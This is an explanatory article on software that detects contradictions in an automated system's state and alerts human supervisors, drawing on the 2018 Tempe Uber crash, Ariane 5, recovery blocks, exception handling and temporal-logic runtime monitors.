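# Software that alerts human supervisors when an automated system contradicts itself

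## What an inconsistent state is and why a supervisor must be told

An automated system acts on a stored description of the world, which includes sensor readings, records, predictions and a log of its own past actions. The system is in an inconsistent state when parts of that description contradict each other or break a rule that the system should always satisfy. For example, a controller's memory may record that a valve is closed and also that liquid is flowing through it. Software can look for such contradictions while a system runs and alert the supervisor, the person responsible for watching the system and correcting it. Inconsistent states occur in ordinary programs, in machinery with faulty sensors, and in AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results.

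### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental driving system. The system was doing all the driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's recordings. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) gives the following sequence, in which every classification after the first came from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

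| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman and bicycle | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
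| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; audible alert |

To predict where an object would go, the software combined a goal typical of its class (a vehicle in a lane travels along the lane) with its tracking history, the positions already recorded for it. Whenever the classification changed, the software treated the object as new and stopped using the history. An object newly classified as "other" had neither a history nor a goal, so the software assumed it was standing still. The design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. As she walked across the road, her recorded positions moved steadily towards the car's lane, but the software repeatedly predicted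 that she would stand still or travel along the road.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt onset of braking. The design then held back any braking for one second. During that second the software could verify the hazard or work out another path, or the operator could take over, but the software did not alert her when the second began. Uber included the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently to avoid hazards that did not exist. When the second ended, the braking that the design permitted could no longer prevent the collision. In that case the design called for an audible alert and a gradual slowdown. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit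 the woman at 39 miles per hour. The driving system did not report a sensor or system failure at any point in the trip.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention. She was streaming a television show on her phone, looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The Board estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and lax oversight of its operators among the contributing causes. The Board thought momentary suppression may be reasonable in a system still under development, where engineers have to expect false alarms, but it objected to combining this with a rule against braking hard when doing so would only reduce the severity of a collision.

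So the late alert alone does not explain the death. But the operator had responded to an alert about 19 minutes earlier, taking manual control 3 seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging.

### Fault, error and failure

People use fault, error and failure more or less interchangeably, which makes a case like this hard to discuss. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes them as links in a causal chain. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error, such as a bug, a broken sensor or a wrong decision. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and an error can disappear without consequence, for example when a program overwrites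 a bad value before anything uses it.

The chain repeats at every level of a system, because the failure of one component acts as a fault in whatever depends on it. In Tempe, one fault was the rule that dropped an object's history whenever its class changed. The resulting error was a prediction that a walking woman would stand still. The motion planner made a bad plan from that prediction, and the car as a whole failed when it did not brake for the woman in the road.

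Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by whether a system does what it is meant to do, and they allow that its written specification may be faulty. This explains how a car could kill someone without reporting a failure, because the suppression, the weak slowdown and the late alert all followed the design. Their definition of a fault also leaves room for argument, since someone has to judge what counts as one. They count a person's omission as a fault, so if the car and its operator are studied as one system, the inattention that the NTSB named and the dropped history are both faults.

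### When a contradiction is visible

An inconsistent state is an error, or at least the sign of one, that shows itself as a contradiction. Take a tank with one outlet valve and nothing flowing in. Let *h* be the level of the liquid, *A* the area of its surface and *q* the flow out. Liquid does not vanish, so

*A* × (rate at which *h* falls) = *q*.

When the valve is closed, *q* is zero and the level must stay constant. Suppose the valve's position sensor reads closed, but the level in a tank with a surface of 5 square metres falls by 1 centimetre a minute. Then 50 litres a minute are leaving through an outlet that is supposedly shut.

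The rule "if the valve is closed, the tank's level stays steady" is an invariant, a condition that should always hold. A violation proves that something is wrong but doesn't show what. The valve's position sensor may be stuck, the valve may be leaking, or the level gauge may be drifting. The tank may also have a hole, in which case both sensors are right and the rule doesn't account for leaks from the tank.

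The inference also runs in one direction only. A broken invariant shows that some reading, or the rule itself, is false, but an unbroken one does not show that the readings are true. A supervisor can therefore meet three quite different situations:

- **The controller crashes.** The display freezes or goes blank, and the loss is usually obvious.
- **The controller runs on with a contradiction in its state,** as with the closed valve and the falling level. Software that contains the right rule can detect this and raise an alert.
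- **The state is wrong but consistent.** Suppose that the position sensor and the level gauge share a power supply, and that a fault in it leaves both stuck at their last readings. The valve reads closed, the level reads steady, the invariant holds, and the tank drains.

In the last case, no check that uses only those two readings can find the error. Finding it takes other evidence, such as a flow meter further down the pipe or an in-person inspection. Avižienis and colleagues call an error latent until a message or signal indicates it, and they call a failure unsignaled if it comes without a warning signal. An unsignaled failure is also called a silent failure, but Avižienis and colleagues use that term only for a system that delivers no service at all.

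The Tempe crash falls between a visible contradiction and a consistent mistake. At most single moments, the software had a coherent picture of a stationary object near the car's path. Only a comparison of successive moments would have exposed the contradiction, and the software dropped that comparison each time it changed the object's label. Whether an error can be detected therefore depends on what a system keeps and compares, which designers can change. After the crash, Uber revised its software to use an object's earlier positions even when the label changes. In Uber's own simulation of the accident, a version from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. That version could also predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping the history.

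### From detection to correction

The five steps from a contradiction to its repair are detection, containment, location, notification and correction. In the tank example, detection is the check that finds a closed valve incompatible with a falling level. Containment stops the error from spreading, for instance by barring the controller from starting a pump to refill a tank that may be leaking onto the floor. Locating the fault means narrowing the possible causes, such as a stuck sensor or a leaking valve, to a diagnosis, which is a set of components whose faults would explain the observations. Notification tells the supervisor about the contradiction, ideally with the likely causes and the time left to act. For correction, someone must fix both the false entry in the controller's memory and the sensor that produced it, because a broken sensor will soon produce another false entry. Avižienis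 and colleagues likewise separate error handling from fault handling.

The order can change. If the floor is already wet, it makes sense to notify first and locate afterwards.

Detection, notification, the supervisor's reaction and the correction must together take less time than the error takes to do harm. A slow leak may take hours to do harm. In Tempe, the car's radar first detected something 5.6 seconds before impact. On the NTSB's figures, full braking begun about 2 seconds before impact would have stopped the car short of the woman. The operator had needed 3 seconds to respond to the earlier alert, so a useful warning would have had to sound about 5 seconds before impact, roughly half a second after the radar's first detection. One reaction by one driver is weak evidence, but it suggests that an alert at the start of the suppression, 1.2 seconds before impact, would also have come too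 late for the operator to prevent the collision.

An automated system needs a human supervisor partly because software is poorly equipped to resolve contradictions in its own data. If the valve sensor and the level gauge disagree and the program has nothing else to consult, it has no grounds for preferring either, but a supervisor can send someone to look. A supervisor can also conclude that the rule is wrong, which is hard for a program that uses the rule as its standard. Repair, too, usually requires someone from outside the system. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish maintenance from fault tolerance because maintenance involves an external agent, such as a repairer, test equipment or a remote reloading of the software.

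The NTSB reviewed research on people who monitor automation and called them very poor at catching its failures, noting that they do worse the more rarely the automation fails. This is a reason to have software do as much of the monitoring as possible and alert the supervisor when something needs human judgment.

Automatic recovery is the better choice when a person has too little time to act. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic brakes were off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its own systems on, assuming ideal sensors and 20 variations of the woman's movement. The automatic brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, too late for an operator who needs 3 seconds, yet they avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations without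 any help from the driver. Automatic recovery is also the only choice where no repairer can go, as on a deep space probe. It is attractive, too, where the remedy takes little effort and is easy to undo, such as a retry or a return to a saved earlier state.

Its weakness is that a false detection now triggers an action instead of a message. Uber reasonably worried about this with hard braking. After the crash, the company removed the suppression period and let the car brake hard even when that would only make a collision less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it had also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour, so the result is weak evidence about faster roads.

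A system that recovers from faults by itself should still report them. Some systems mask faults by continuously compensating for them with spare components, so that service is never interrupted. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking can hide a gradual and eventually fatal loss of those spares. A supervisor who isn't told until the last spare is gone has had no chance to replace the others.

### What developers reported

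There is little evidence on how far developers build this chain into real systems. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports an anonymous survey of people who had worked on autonomous systems or with model-based software engineering, a method that builds programs from formal models. Respondents answered the survey between April and June 2019, about six years before the paper was published. Of those who named their field, 40% were in the space industry, and only 12% of the autonomous components in the survey used machine learning, so the survey describes an older kind of system than today's AI agents.

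Of the 110 participants, 34 answered the questions about monitoring a running system, and they could choose several answers. The most common method was monitoring the values and ranges of variables (29%), followed by monitoring requirements (21%) and cross-checking that commanded actions had achieved their intended results (16%). The most common method can miss a contradiction. A range check on the leaking tank would not detect a problem, because "closed" is a permitted valve position and the level stays within its limits for a long time. A cross-check would compare the command to close the valve with how the level then changed.

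When developers were asked how their systems handled violations and errors, the most common answer was notifying a human operator (30%), followed by handing control to the operator (20%) and acting autonomously (16%). Respondents could choose more than one answer, but the published percentages add up to nearly 100, so they are probably shares of all answers, and the proportion of developers whose systems notify someone may be well above 30%. All these figures are rough, because the survey had only 34 volunteers, whom the researchers recruited through contacts, mailing lists and conferences. For each of the four kinds of task in the survey, from gathering information to taking action, at least half of the autonomous components operated with full autonomy, yet about half of the answers on handling errors involved passing the problem to a person. None of the research questions concerned how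 much time that person then had.

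## Checks inside the program and what happens when one fails

A range check is one of several tests that programmers can build into the program itself. The general form is an assertion, a statement that tests an invariant and signals when it is false. In the tank's controller, an assertion might state that the level is never below zero. Programmers often attach assertions to a routine, a named piece of code that other parts of the program can call. A precondition must hold when the routine starts, and a postcondition must hold when it ends. A routine that opens the outlet valve could have the precondition that the vessel downstream has room, and the postcondition that the valve's position sensor reads open. The distinction helps locate a fault, because a broken precondition usually points to whatever called the routine, while a broken postcondition points to the routine or the equipment it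 controls.

A range check compares a value with fixed limits, and a type check confirms that it is the right kind of value, such as a number where the program needs one. Many programming languages check types before the program runs, but data from sensors and other machines arrive later, so the program must check them on arrival. Other checks concern the path the program takes. *Design of self-checking software* includes tests for infinite loops and wrong branches, as well as tests of data values and data structures.

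When a check fails, the program usually raises an exception, a signal that interrupts the normal sequence of instructions and passes control to a handler, code written for such events. The processor can also raise exceptions, for instance when the result of a calculation is too large for the space reserved for it. The University of Auckland lecture notes *Things That Go Wrong* explain that a programmer's check is more useful for diagnosis than a processor exception because the programmer knows which variables the check compares and what they mean, whereas the processor's exception gives little more than the position in the code where the calculation stopped.

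### A check on the tank

The rule for the tank with a closed valve is a special case of a mass balance. The level should change by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the area of the surface. In outline, the check looks like this:

```
once a minute:
    expected_change = (inflow - outflow) * 1 minute / area
    measured_change = level_now - level_one_minute_ago
    residual = measured_change - expected_change

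    if size of residual > tolerance:
        save a record of the check
        alert the supervisor
```

The residual is the measured change in level minus the change the rule predicts. In the earlier example, nothing flows in, and the controller assumes nothing flows out because the valve reads closed, so the predicted change is zero. The level falls by 10 millimetres, which makes the residual −10 millimetres.

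The tolerance allows for imprecise sensors. If each reading of the gauge can be wrong by 2 millimetres either way, two readings can differ by 4 millimetres when no liquid has moved, and a smaller tolerance would produce false alarms. But 4 millimetres in this tank is 20 litres, so a leak slower than 20 litres a minute can pass the check. Comparing readings ten minutes apart lowers that figure to 2 litres a minute but delays the alert.

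An alert that says only "mass balance failed" would leave the supervisor with almost nothing to work on. A useful record has at least four parts:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule broken | Change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ area, within 4 mm |
| Time | Between 14:06 and 14:07 |
| Values | Level 2.31 m, then 2.30 m; inflow 0; outflow 0; residual −10 mm |
| Upstream cause | Outflow set to 0 because the valve's position sensor read closed; that reading last changed at 13:52 |

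The last row takes the most work because the program has to track where each value came from. It is also where the supervisor learns that the controller inferred the outflow from a sensor that may be stuck, and that nobody measured it. The entry gives only a possible cause, since the level gauge could equally be wrong.

### Responses to a failed check

The simplest response to a failed check is to halt the program. This stops a wrong value from spreading and makes the problem hard to overlook. Halting suits a program that prints invoices, where the main harm is delay, but it is riskier for a program that controls equipment. If the tank's controller halts while a pump is filling the tank, the pump may run until the tank overflows, unless engineers have set the pump to switch off automatically when the controller stops sending signals.

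Alternatively, the program can return to a saved state, a method called rollback. It stores a copy of its data from time to time and restores the latest copy when a check fails. This removes the error but not the fault that caused it. A passing disturbance may not recur, but a bug will produce the same error when the same input arrives again. Rollback also restores only the computer's memory, so it can't return liquid to a tank that the program has already drained. Johnson, in *Software Design Techniques*, a set of lecture slides, raises the case of a module that has already acted on the equipment before its check fails.

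The program can instead switch to an alternative, such as a spare sensor or a second routine for the same job, or continue in a reduced mode. In a reduced mode, the tank's controller might block the pump from starting but still display the level. The program can also log the failed check and carry on, which makes sense when the check is new and may itself be wrong. However, no one will know about the failure unless they read the log.

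*Self-Aware Synthetic Forces*, by Beard, Nielsen and Kiessel, describes a program that chooses its response according to which checks failed. They added checks to TacAir-Soar, a system of more than 7,500 rules that flies simulated military aircraft. The checks test broad conditions, such as whether the aircraft is close to its waypoint, facing it and moving towards it. There is also a time limit, because an aircraft can satisfy every other condition and still take far too long to reach its goal. If the aircraft is not facing the waypoint, the obvious remedy is to turn towards it. But if the program recognises a more specific situation, such as pursuit of an enemy aircraft, it postpones the original goal instead. It can also give up the goal or radio for help. When it has no suitable remedy, it tries actions by trial and error, which is tolerable in a simulator but much less so with a real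 aircraft or tank.

### Recovery blocks

The recovery block combines a check, a rollback and an alternative in one structure. Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle, proposed it in 1975. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), a reprint of that paper, is aimed at errors from design faults that remain in finished software, rather than just the occasional hardware malfunction. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, gives the procedure in detail:

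1. The program enters the block. From then on, just before the code inside first changes a variable that also exists outside the block, the system saves the old value.
2. The program runs the primary alternate, which is the preferred version of the code.
3. An acceptance test examines the result. The test is a true-or-false expression that changes nothing itself, and it can compare new values with the saved ones.
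4. If the result passes, the program keeps it and moves on. The other alternates never run.
5. If the result fails, or the code crashes or exceeds its time limit, the system restores the saved values and runs the next alternate as though the first had never started.
6. If every alternate fails, the whole block fails. If it sits inside a larger block, the system restores the state saved for that block and tries its next alternate.

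Melliar-Smith illustrates this with a program that sorts a list of numbers. The alternates are three sorting methods, with the fastest first. The acceptance test checks that the result is in order and that its sum equals the sum of the original list. A full check that the result contains the same numbers would take more computation, but the simpler test can miss errors. If a bug turned the list 1, 4, 4 into 2, 3, 4, the wrong list would pass because it is in order and both sums are 9.

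Later alternates can also produce a less complete result. In another of Melliar-Smith's examples, a program has to add an item to a sequence. The first two alternates try different methods. If both fail, the third leaves the sequence as it was and warns that the item is lost. The fourth keeps only the new item and warns that the sequence is lost, and the last starts an empty sequence and reports both losses. The program around the block can continue with any of these results, and the supervisor learns from the warnings what was lost.

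When a full alternate succeeds, the error log is the only evidence that the first one failed. The system doesn't try to diagnose the fault, because restoring the state erases the faulty code's effects. The log therefore has to survive the rollback, or that evidence will be lost. The log also helps engineers find acceptance tests that reject good results. It doesn't help with bad results that a test accepted, because the program never recorded a problem.

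How much reliability does all this buy? Let *f* be the small probability that running the code creates an error, and *g* the probability that the acceptance test misses an error. For a single block with at least two alternates, and with faults that are independent of one another, Melliar-Smith's formulas reduce to

probability of an undetected error ≈ *g* × *f*.

If the test misses one error in ten, the block lets through about a tenth of the errors. Adding a third or fourth alternate hardly changes this fraction, but improving the test reduces it a lot.

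But some faults are not independent. The people who write the alternates and the person who writes the test can misread the specification in the same way. If *F* is the probability of an error from such a shared fault, the total probability of an undetected error is about *gf* + *F* with the block and *f* + *F* without it, because the block does not catch these errors. If *f* is 0.001, *F* is 0.0005 and *g* is 0.1, the block reduces the total from 0.0015 to 0.0006. If thorough testing has already removed most of the independent faults, so that *f* is 0.0001 and *F* is 0.0004, the block only reduces the total from 0.0005 to 0.00041.

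This is why Melliar-Smith concluded that recovery blocks could not by themselves make flight-control software reliable enough. He thought they were more useful for changing software that already worked. The new version can run as the primary alternate, and the old, carefully validated version takes over if the new one fails an equally well validated test.

Rollback poses a further problem when programs exchange messages. If one program rolls back to a point before it sent a message, the program that received the message now holds data that the sender, in its restored state, has not sent. The receiver must then roll back too, which may undo messages that it sent to others. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, call this the domino effect, in which one error can leave a whole group of programs unable to recover. To address it, Randell proposed the "conversation"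 in 1975, a recovery strategy for programs that interact.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds after its main engine's ignition sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of an independent investigation board, traces the loss to the way the software responded after one of its checks correctly detected an error.

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside as a backup with identical hardware and software. Each ran a function that aligned its sensors before launch. The results were useful only before lift-off, but the function kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had added this extra running time years earlier so that the older Ariane 4 could restart its countdown quickly after a short hold. Ariane 5 did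 not need it, but the function stayed in the software so that the two rockets would have it in common.

The software converted one of the function's results, a value related to horizontal speed, from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that risked causing an exception in such operations. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% and partly because they believed the three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The value related to horizontal speed was one of the three, and their belief about it was correct for Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster, and the units' specification did not include its trajectory.

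The number became too large for its allotted space 36.7 seconds after the start of ignition. The backup unit's processor raised an exception, and the software followed its specification, which required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, saving the details in memory and shutting down its processor. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same for the same reason. The rocket's main computer could not switch to the backup, which had already stopped. The active unit was now sending a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

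The fault was a false assumption about the rocket's speed, built into an unprotected conversion. A check in the main computer could have rejected the diagnostic pattern, but by then both units had stopped and no other source of guidance remained. Stopping only the alignment function when the conversion failed would have saved the flight, because nothing needed that function's result.

Lions attributes the shutdown rule to a culture of preparing only for random hardware failures. When a component fails at random, it is sensible to shut it down and switch to an identical spare. But a design fault is present in the spare too, so the rule shut down two healthy units. The board recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best available data, that exceptions should be confined to the task that raised them, and that engineers should identify and check every assumption the code makes about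 the values it receives.

The flight also showed the drawback of transmitting too little data about a failure. The design sent failure details to the ground only for the unit that failed first. For the other unit, investigators had to rely on hardware recovered from debris scattered over about 12 square kilometres of mostly mangrove swamp and savanna. The board asked for transmissions to include more data whenever a component fails.

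### Whether to keep the checks on, and whether to stop

Programmers disagree about whether to keep assertions in software that is in service. Some languages make them easy to leave out. In C, a setting called NDEBUG removes the standard assertions when the program is built, and Java ignores assertions unless someone turns them on. One reason to leave them out is speed, which can be a real constraint, as the 80% workload limit on Ariane shows. Another is that a failed assertion typically ends the program, so a mistaken assertion can bring down a system that was working. The computer scientist Tony Hoare gave the classic reply in *Hints on Programming Language Design* (1973), where he compared programmers who remove their checks before real use to a sailor who wears a life jacket on dry land and takes it off at sea.

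The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions, whether to run a check and what to do when it fails. Standard assertions tie these together by stopping the program when a check fails. A team that fears crashes can keep the check and replace the halt with an alert. The check still slows the program, but only barely if it runs once a minute, like the tank's mass balance. Removing checks also carries a small risk, because if an assertion changes a variable as well as testing it, the program behaves differently without it.

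The harder disagreement is over whether a program should stop when a check fails. Those in favour of stopping argue that after an invariant fails, nobody knows how much of the remaining state is wrong. Melliar-Smith supports this premise, warning that a design fault in one part of a system can corrupt another, seemingly unconnected part and produce plausible but misleading results. A program that carries on may write those results into its backups or act on them. Lions argues against stopping equipment that a mission depends on, and objects to a rule that allows or even requires a software exception to halt the processor.

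I find neither position convincing as a general rule, and the choice seems to depend mostly on whether the system has a safe state to stop in. A program that transfers money can refuse the next transfer and wait for a person, but a rocket in flight cannot wait. Ariane's units could not restart either, because recalculating their orientation in flight was too difficult. The choice also depends on whether the software can confine the error. When the failed check belongs to a function that nothing else relies on, stopping only that function avoids most of the risk of either approach. Some systems have neither a safe state to stop in nor a way to confine the error. For any real-time system that could be dangerous, the University of Auckland notes give first priority to regaining control, by identifying the unexpected state the system has reached and then moving it to a known one.

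### How well the checks work

*The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall, 1990) reports the best-known experiment on such checks. The researchers hired 24 computer science graduate students from two American universities and gave them the specification of an aerospace program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a target. Each student first designed checks from the specification alone, then read the code of one of eight existing programs and added more checks. Three students worked independently on each program. The researchers then ran the modified programs to see which faults the checks exposed.

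The results varied greatly between students. Checks based on the specification worked better when combined with checks based on the code. Some checks missed errors they might have caught because students had put them in the wrong place, and others signalled errors that did not exist. Students also introduced new faults as they edited the programs. Yet the checks exposed faults missed by an earlier test that compared the outputs of 28 versions of the program on a million random inputs. The researchers said this was because a check inside a program can examine intermediate values, whereas voting between versions compares only final results.

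The students checked programs they had not written and worked on a single application, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often an experienced engineer's checks would succeed. It does show that an added check needs testing, like any other change to a program.

Studies of working software can't show what would have happened without the checks, but they cover far more code. *Assert Use in GitHub Projects* (Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues, 2015) examined popular open-source programs in C and C++ and found significantly fewer defects in functions that contained assertions. *Revisiting Assert Use in GitHub Projects* (Kochhar and Lo, 2017) partly repeated the study on 185 Java projects totaling about 20 million lines, and again found a relationship between assertions and fewer defects, which was small but statistically significant. Both studies also found that developers who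 add assertions tend to know the code better and to have written more of it, so the assertions may explain only part of the difference in defects. Neither result shows how quickly an assertion in a running system leads someone to a fault, which matters more to a supervisor.

### Exceptions that disappear

A program can detect an error perfectly well and then discard the news. Programmers call this swallowing an exception, and it often begins as a reasonable attempt to keep the program running:

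```
try:
    level_now = read_level_gauge()
if any exception occurs:
    level_now = level_one_minute_ago
```

If the gauge stops responding, this handler supplies the previous reading, so the controller does not crash. One missed reading would do no harm. But if the gauge keeps failing to respond while the closed valve leaks, the recorded level remains constant and the mass balance holds every minute as the tank drains. The check on the tank can no longer detect the leak because the state is wrong but consistent, and the handler has suppressed the gauge's exception, which was the one clear sign of trouble.

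Handlers that catch every kind of exception hide failed checks most easily. A programmer may write one to deal with a brief communication fault, but it will also catch the error caused by a mistyped variable name. In Python, a handler for general exceptions also catches failed assertions, so one careless handler can hide every assertion failure in the code it surrounds.

Other handlers report the error but lose its cause. Suppose the gauge's driver raises the exception "no reply from level gauge after 2 seconds". A routine above it catches this and raises "could not update tank", and a third routine turns that into "operation failed". The supervisor receives an alert but can't tell from it that the problem began with the gauge. Java and Python both let a new exception include the original, so the supervisor can see the chain of causes if programmers use the feature and the alert displays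 the chain.

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) shows how much damage poor handlers can do. It examines 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many computers. Of the failures that brought down a whole system or affected most of its users, 92% resulted from mishandling a non-fatal error that the software had explicitly signalled. In about a third of these severe cases, the mistake in the handler was trivial. Some handlers were empty, only wrote to a log, or contained just a programmer's note to finish them later. Others shut down the whole system in response to an exception that covered minor problems as well as serious ones. The sample consists only of failures, so it can't show how often handlers work as intended.

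For the tank, the handler should store the level as missing, keep the original exception and its time, and alert the supervisor if the gauge gives no reading for longer than a leak can safely go unnoticed. Without a level, the program can't run the mass balance check, and it should report that instead of recording a pass.

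## Monitors that check events and model outputs over time

To alert a supervisor when the level gauge has not replied for too long, software must track what happened and when. Many other rules depend on history. For example, a rule might forbid the pump that fills the tank from starting until the gauge has passed a self-test. When the pump starts, the readings may look normal even if the test never took place. Runtime verification checks such rules while a system runs. An engineer writes the rule in a formal language, and a tool translates it into a monitor that reads the system's trace, which is the sequence of events or states so far.

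### From a rule to a small machine

The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few words about time to ordinary logic. "Always *p*" means that *p* holds at every step, and "eventually *p*" means that it holds at some step, now or later. "*p* until *q*" means that *q* holds at some step and *p* holds at every step before it. The pump rule becomes

(not *start*) until *pass*,

where *start* is true at a step when the pump starts, and *pass* is true when the gauge passes its test.

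LTL describes runs that never end, but a monitor only has the beginning of a run to go on. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts. If *u* is the trace so far, the verdict is

- violated, if no continuation of *u* obeys the rule;
- satisfied, if every continuation of *u* obeys it;
- not yet known, if some continuations obey it and others break it.

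Here is the pump rule applied to a short trace:

| Step | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controller switches on | Not yet known |
| 2 | Self-test begins | Not yet known |
| 3 | Pump starts | Violated |
| 4 | Gauge passes the test | Violated |

The verdict at step 3 is final because no later event can undo the early start. If the last two events had come in the opposite order, the verdict would have become "satisfied" at step 3, and that would have been final too. This is a weakness in the rule, because if someone replaced the gauge a month later, the pump could start before the new gauge's test and the monitor would not react. An engineer who wants a test after every replacement has to write a rule that begins with "always". The definition of "until" also counts the rule as satisfied if both events fall in the same step, so in a system that records one step per second, the pump could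 start half a second too early without the monitor reporting a violation.

Bauer and colleagues generate the monitor automatically, in four stages:

1. The tool takes the rule and its negation and builds an automaton for each. An automaton is a set of states with transitions between them, and each of these two accepts exactly the endless traces that obey its formula.
2. In each automaton, the tool looks for dead ends, which are states from which the automaton can no longer accept any endless trace.
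3. It converts both automata so that each event leads to exactly one next state.
4. It combines them into one machine that follows both at once, and merges states that make no difference to the verdict.

The verdict is "violated" when the automaton for the rule reaches a dead end, and "satisfied" when the automaton for the rule's negation does. The finished machine for the pump rule has three states, one per verdict. It stores its current state instead of the whole trace, and it reaches a final verdict at the earliest event that justifies one.

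In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length *n* of the rule, on the order of 2 to the power 2*ⁿ*, but this rarely matters in practice. Bauer and colleagues ran their tool on 97 rules from a published survey of specifications. For the 54 rules on which a monitor could reach a verdict, the number of states was in the same range as the rule's length.

Runtime verification examines only the run that takes place, while model checking examines every possible run of a model of the system, usually before anyone uses the system. A runtime monitor needs no model, so it also works on equipment whose inner workings are unknown, but it can't reveal violations that don't occur during that run.

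### Rules that no monitor can decide

For the other 43 of the 97 rules, the finished monitor had only one state, "not yet known", so it could never reach a verdict. A typical rule of this kind is that every request must eventually be answered. A gauge that has not replied for a year has not broken this rule, because it might still reply tomorrow. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a short proof that no finite trace can settle whether a run obeys the rule. Any finite trace can be followed by endless requests with no answers, which breaks the rule, or by endless answers, which satisfies it.

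By contrast, a monitor can report a violation of the rule "Every request is answered within five seconds" once five seconds have passed without an answer, because nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The monitor can never declare the rule satisfied, since a later request might go unanswered, but a supervisor mainly needs to hear about violations.

Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace "ugly" if no further events could produce a final verdict. They call a rule monitorable if it has no ugly traces, which means that every finite trace has some possible continuation that produces a verdict. Researchers have also defined "monitorable" in other ways, and Amjad and colleagues arranged the definitions in a hierarchy and checked their proofs by computer. The weakest definition requires only that at least one finite trace leads to a verdict. The strictest requires every endless run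 to produce a verdict after finitely many events.

| Rule | Final verdicts the monitor can reach | Monitorable, as Bauer and colleagues define it |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge passes its test within the first minute | Violated or satisfied, always within a minute | Yes |
| The pump does not start until the gauge passes its test | Violated or satisfied, but possibly neither | Yes |
| Every request is answered within five seconds | Violated | Yes |
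| The gauge passes its test at the second step, or it keeps sending readings for ever | Satisfied, and only at the second step | No |
| Every request is eventually answered | None | No |

The first rule meets even the strictest definition, while the fourth meets only the weakest. If the gauge fails its test at the second step, the monitor is useless from then on.

A requirement that something "eventually" happen therefore needs a deadline if it matters to a supervisor. If a leak does harm after an hour and someone needs 40 minutes to reach the valve, the alert for missing readings must come within 20 minutes of the last good reading. The monitor also needs a clock, because if it runs only when an event arrives and the gauge stops sending anything, the deadline can pass undetected. Bauer and colleagues extend their method to a logic with explicit times, although building the monitors is considerably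 more complicated.

Tools should also warn engineers about undecidable rules before a system goes into service. These rules are easy to detect because the finished machine has no state with a final verdict. Without the warning, a monitor that can never raise an alert looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong.

Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2018), in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, propose a different remedy, a verdict that expresses degrees of violation. A condition that should always hold may lapse once or repeatedly, and a monitor that distinguishes these cases can provide useful information about more rules.

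So far, the monitor has received every relevant event in the right order. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) covers monitors that miss some events, and expands the three verdicts to six. One new verdict means the rule is undefined, given what the monitor can observe. The other two both mean the outcome is still open, but under one the monitor will never find the rule violated, and under the other it will never find the rule satisfied. Suppose an operator can start the pump with a hand switch that leaves no log entry. If the verdict were "will never find it violated", the supervisor would at least know not to wait for an alert.

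When several computers keep their own logs, the order in which entries reach the monitor may be accidental. The monitors in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) give the same verdict for any two traces that differ only in the order of independent events, meaning events that do not affect each other. However, someone has to specify which events are independent, and a mistake could hide a real violation.

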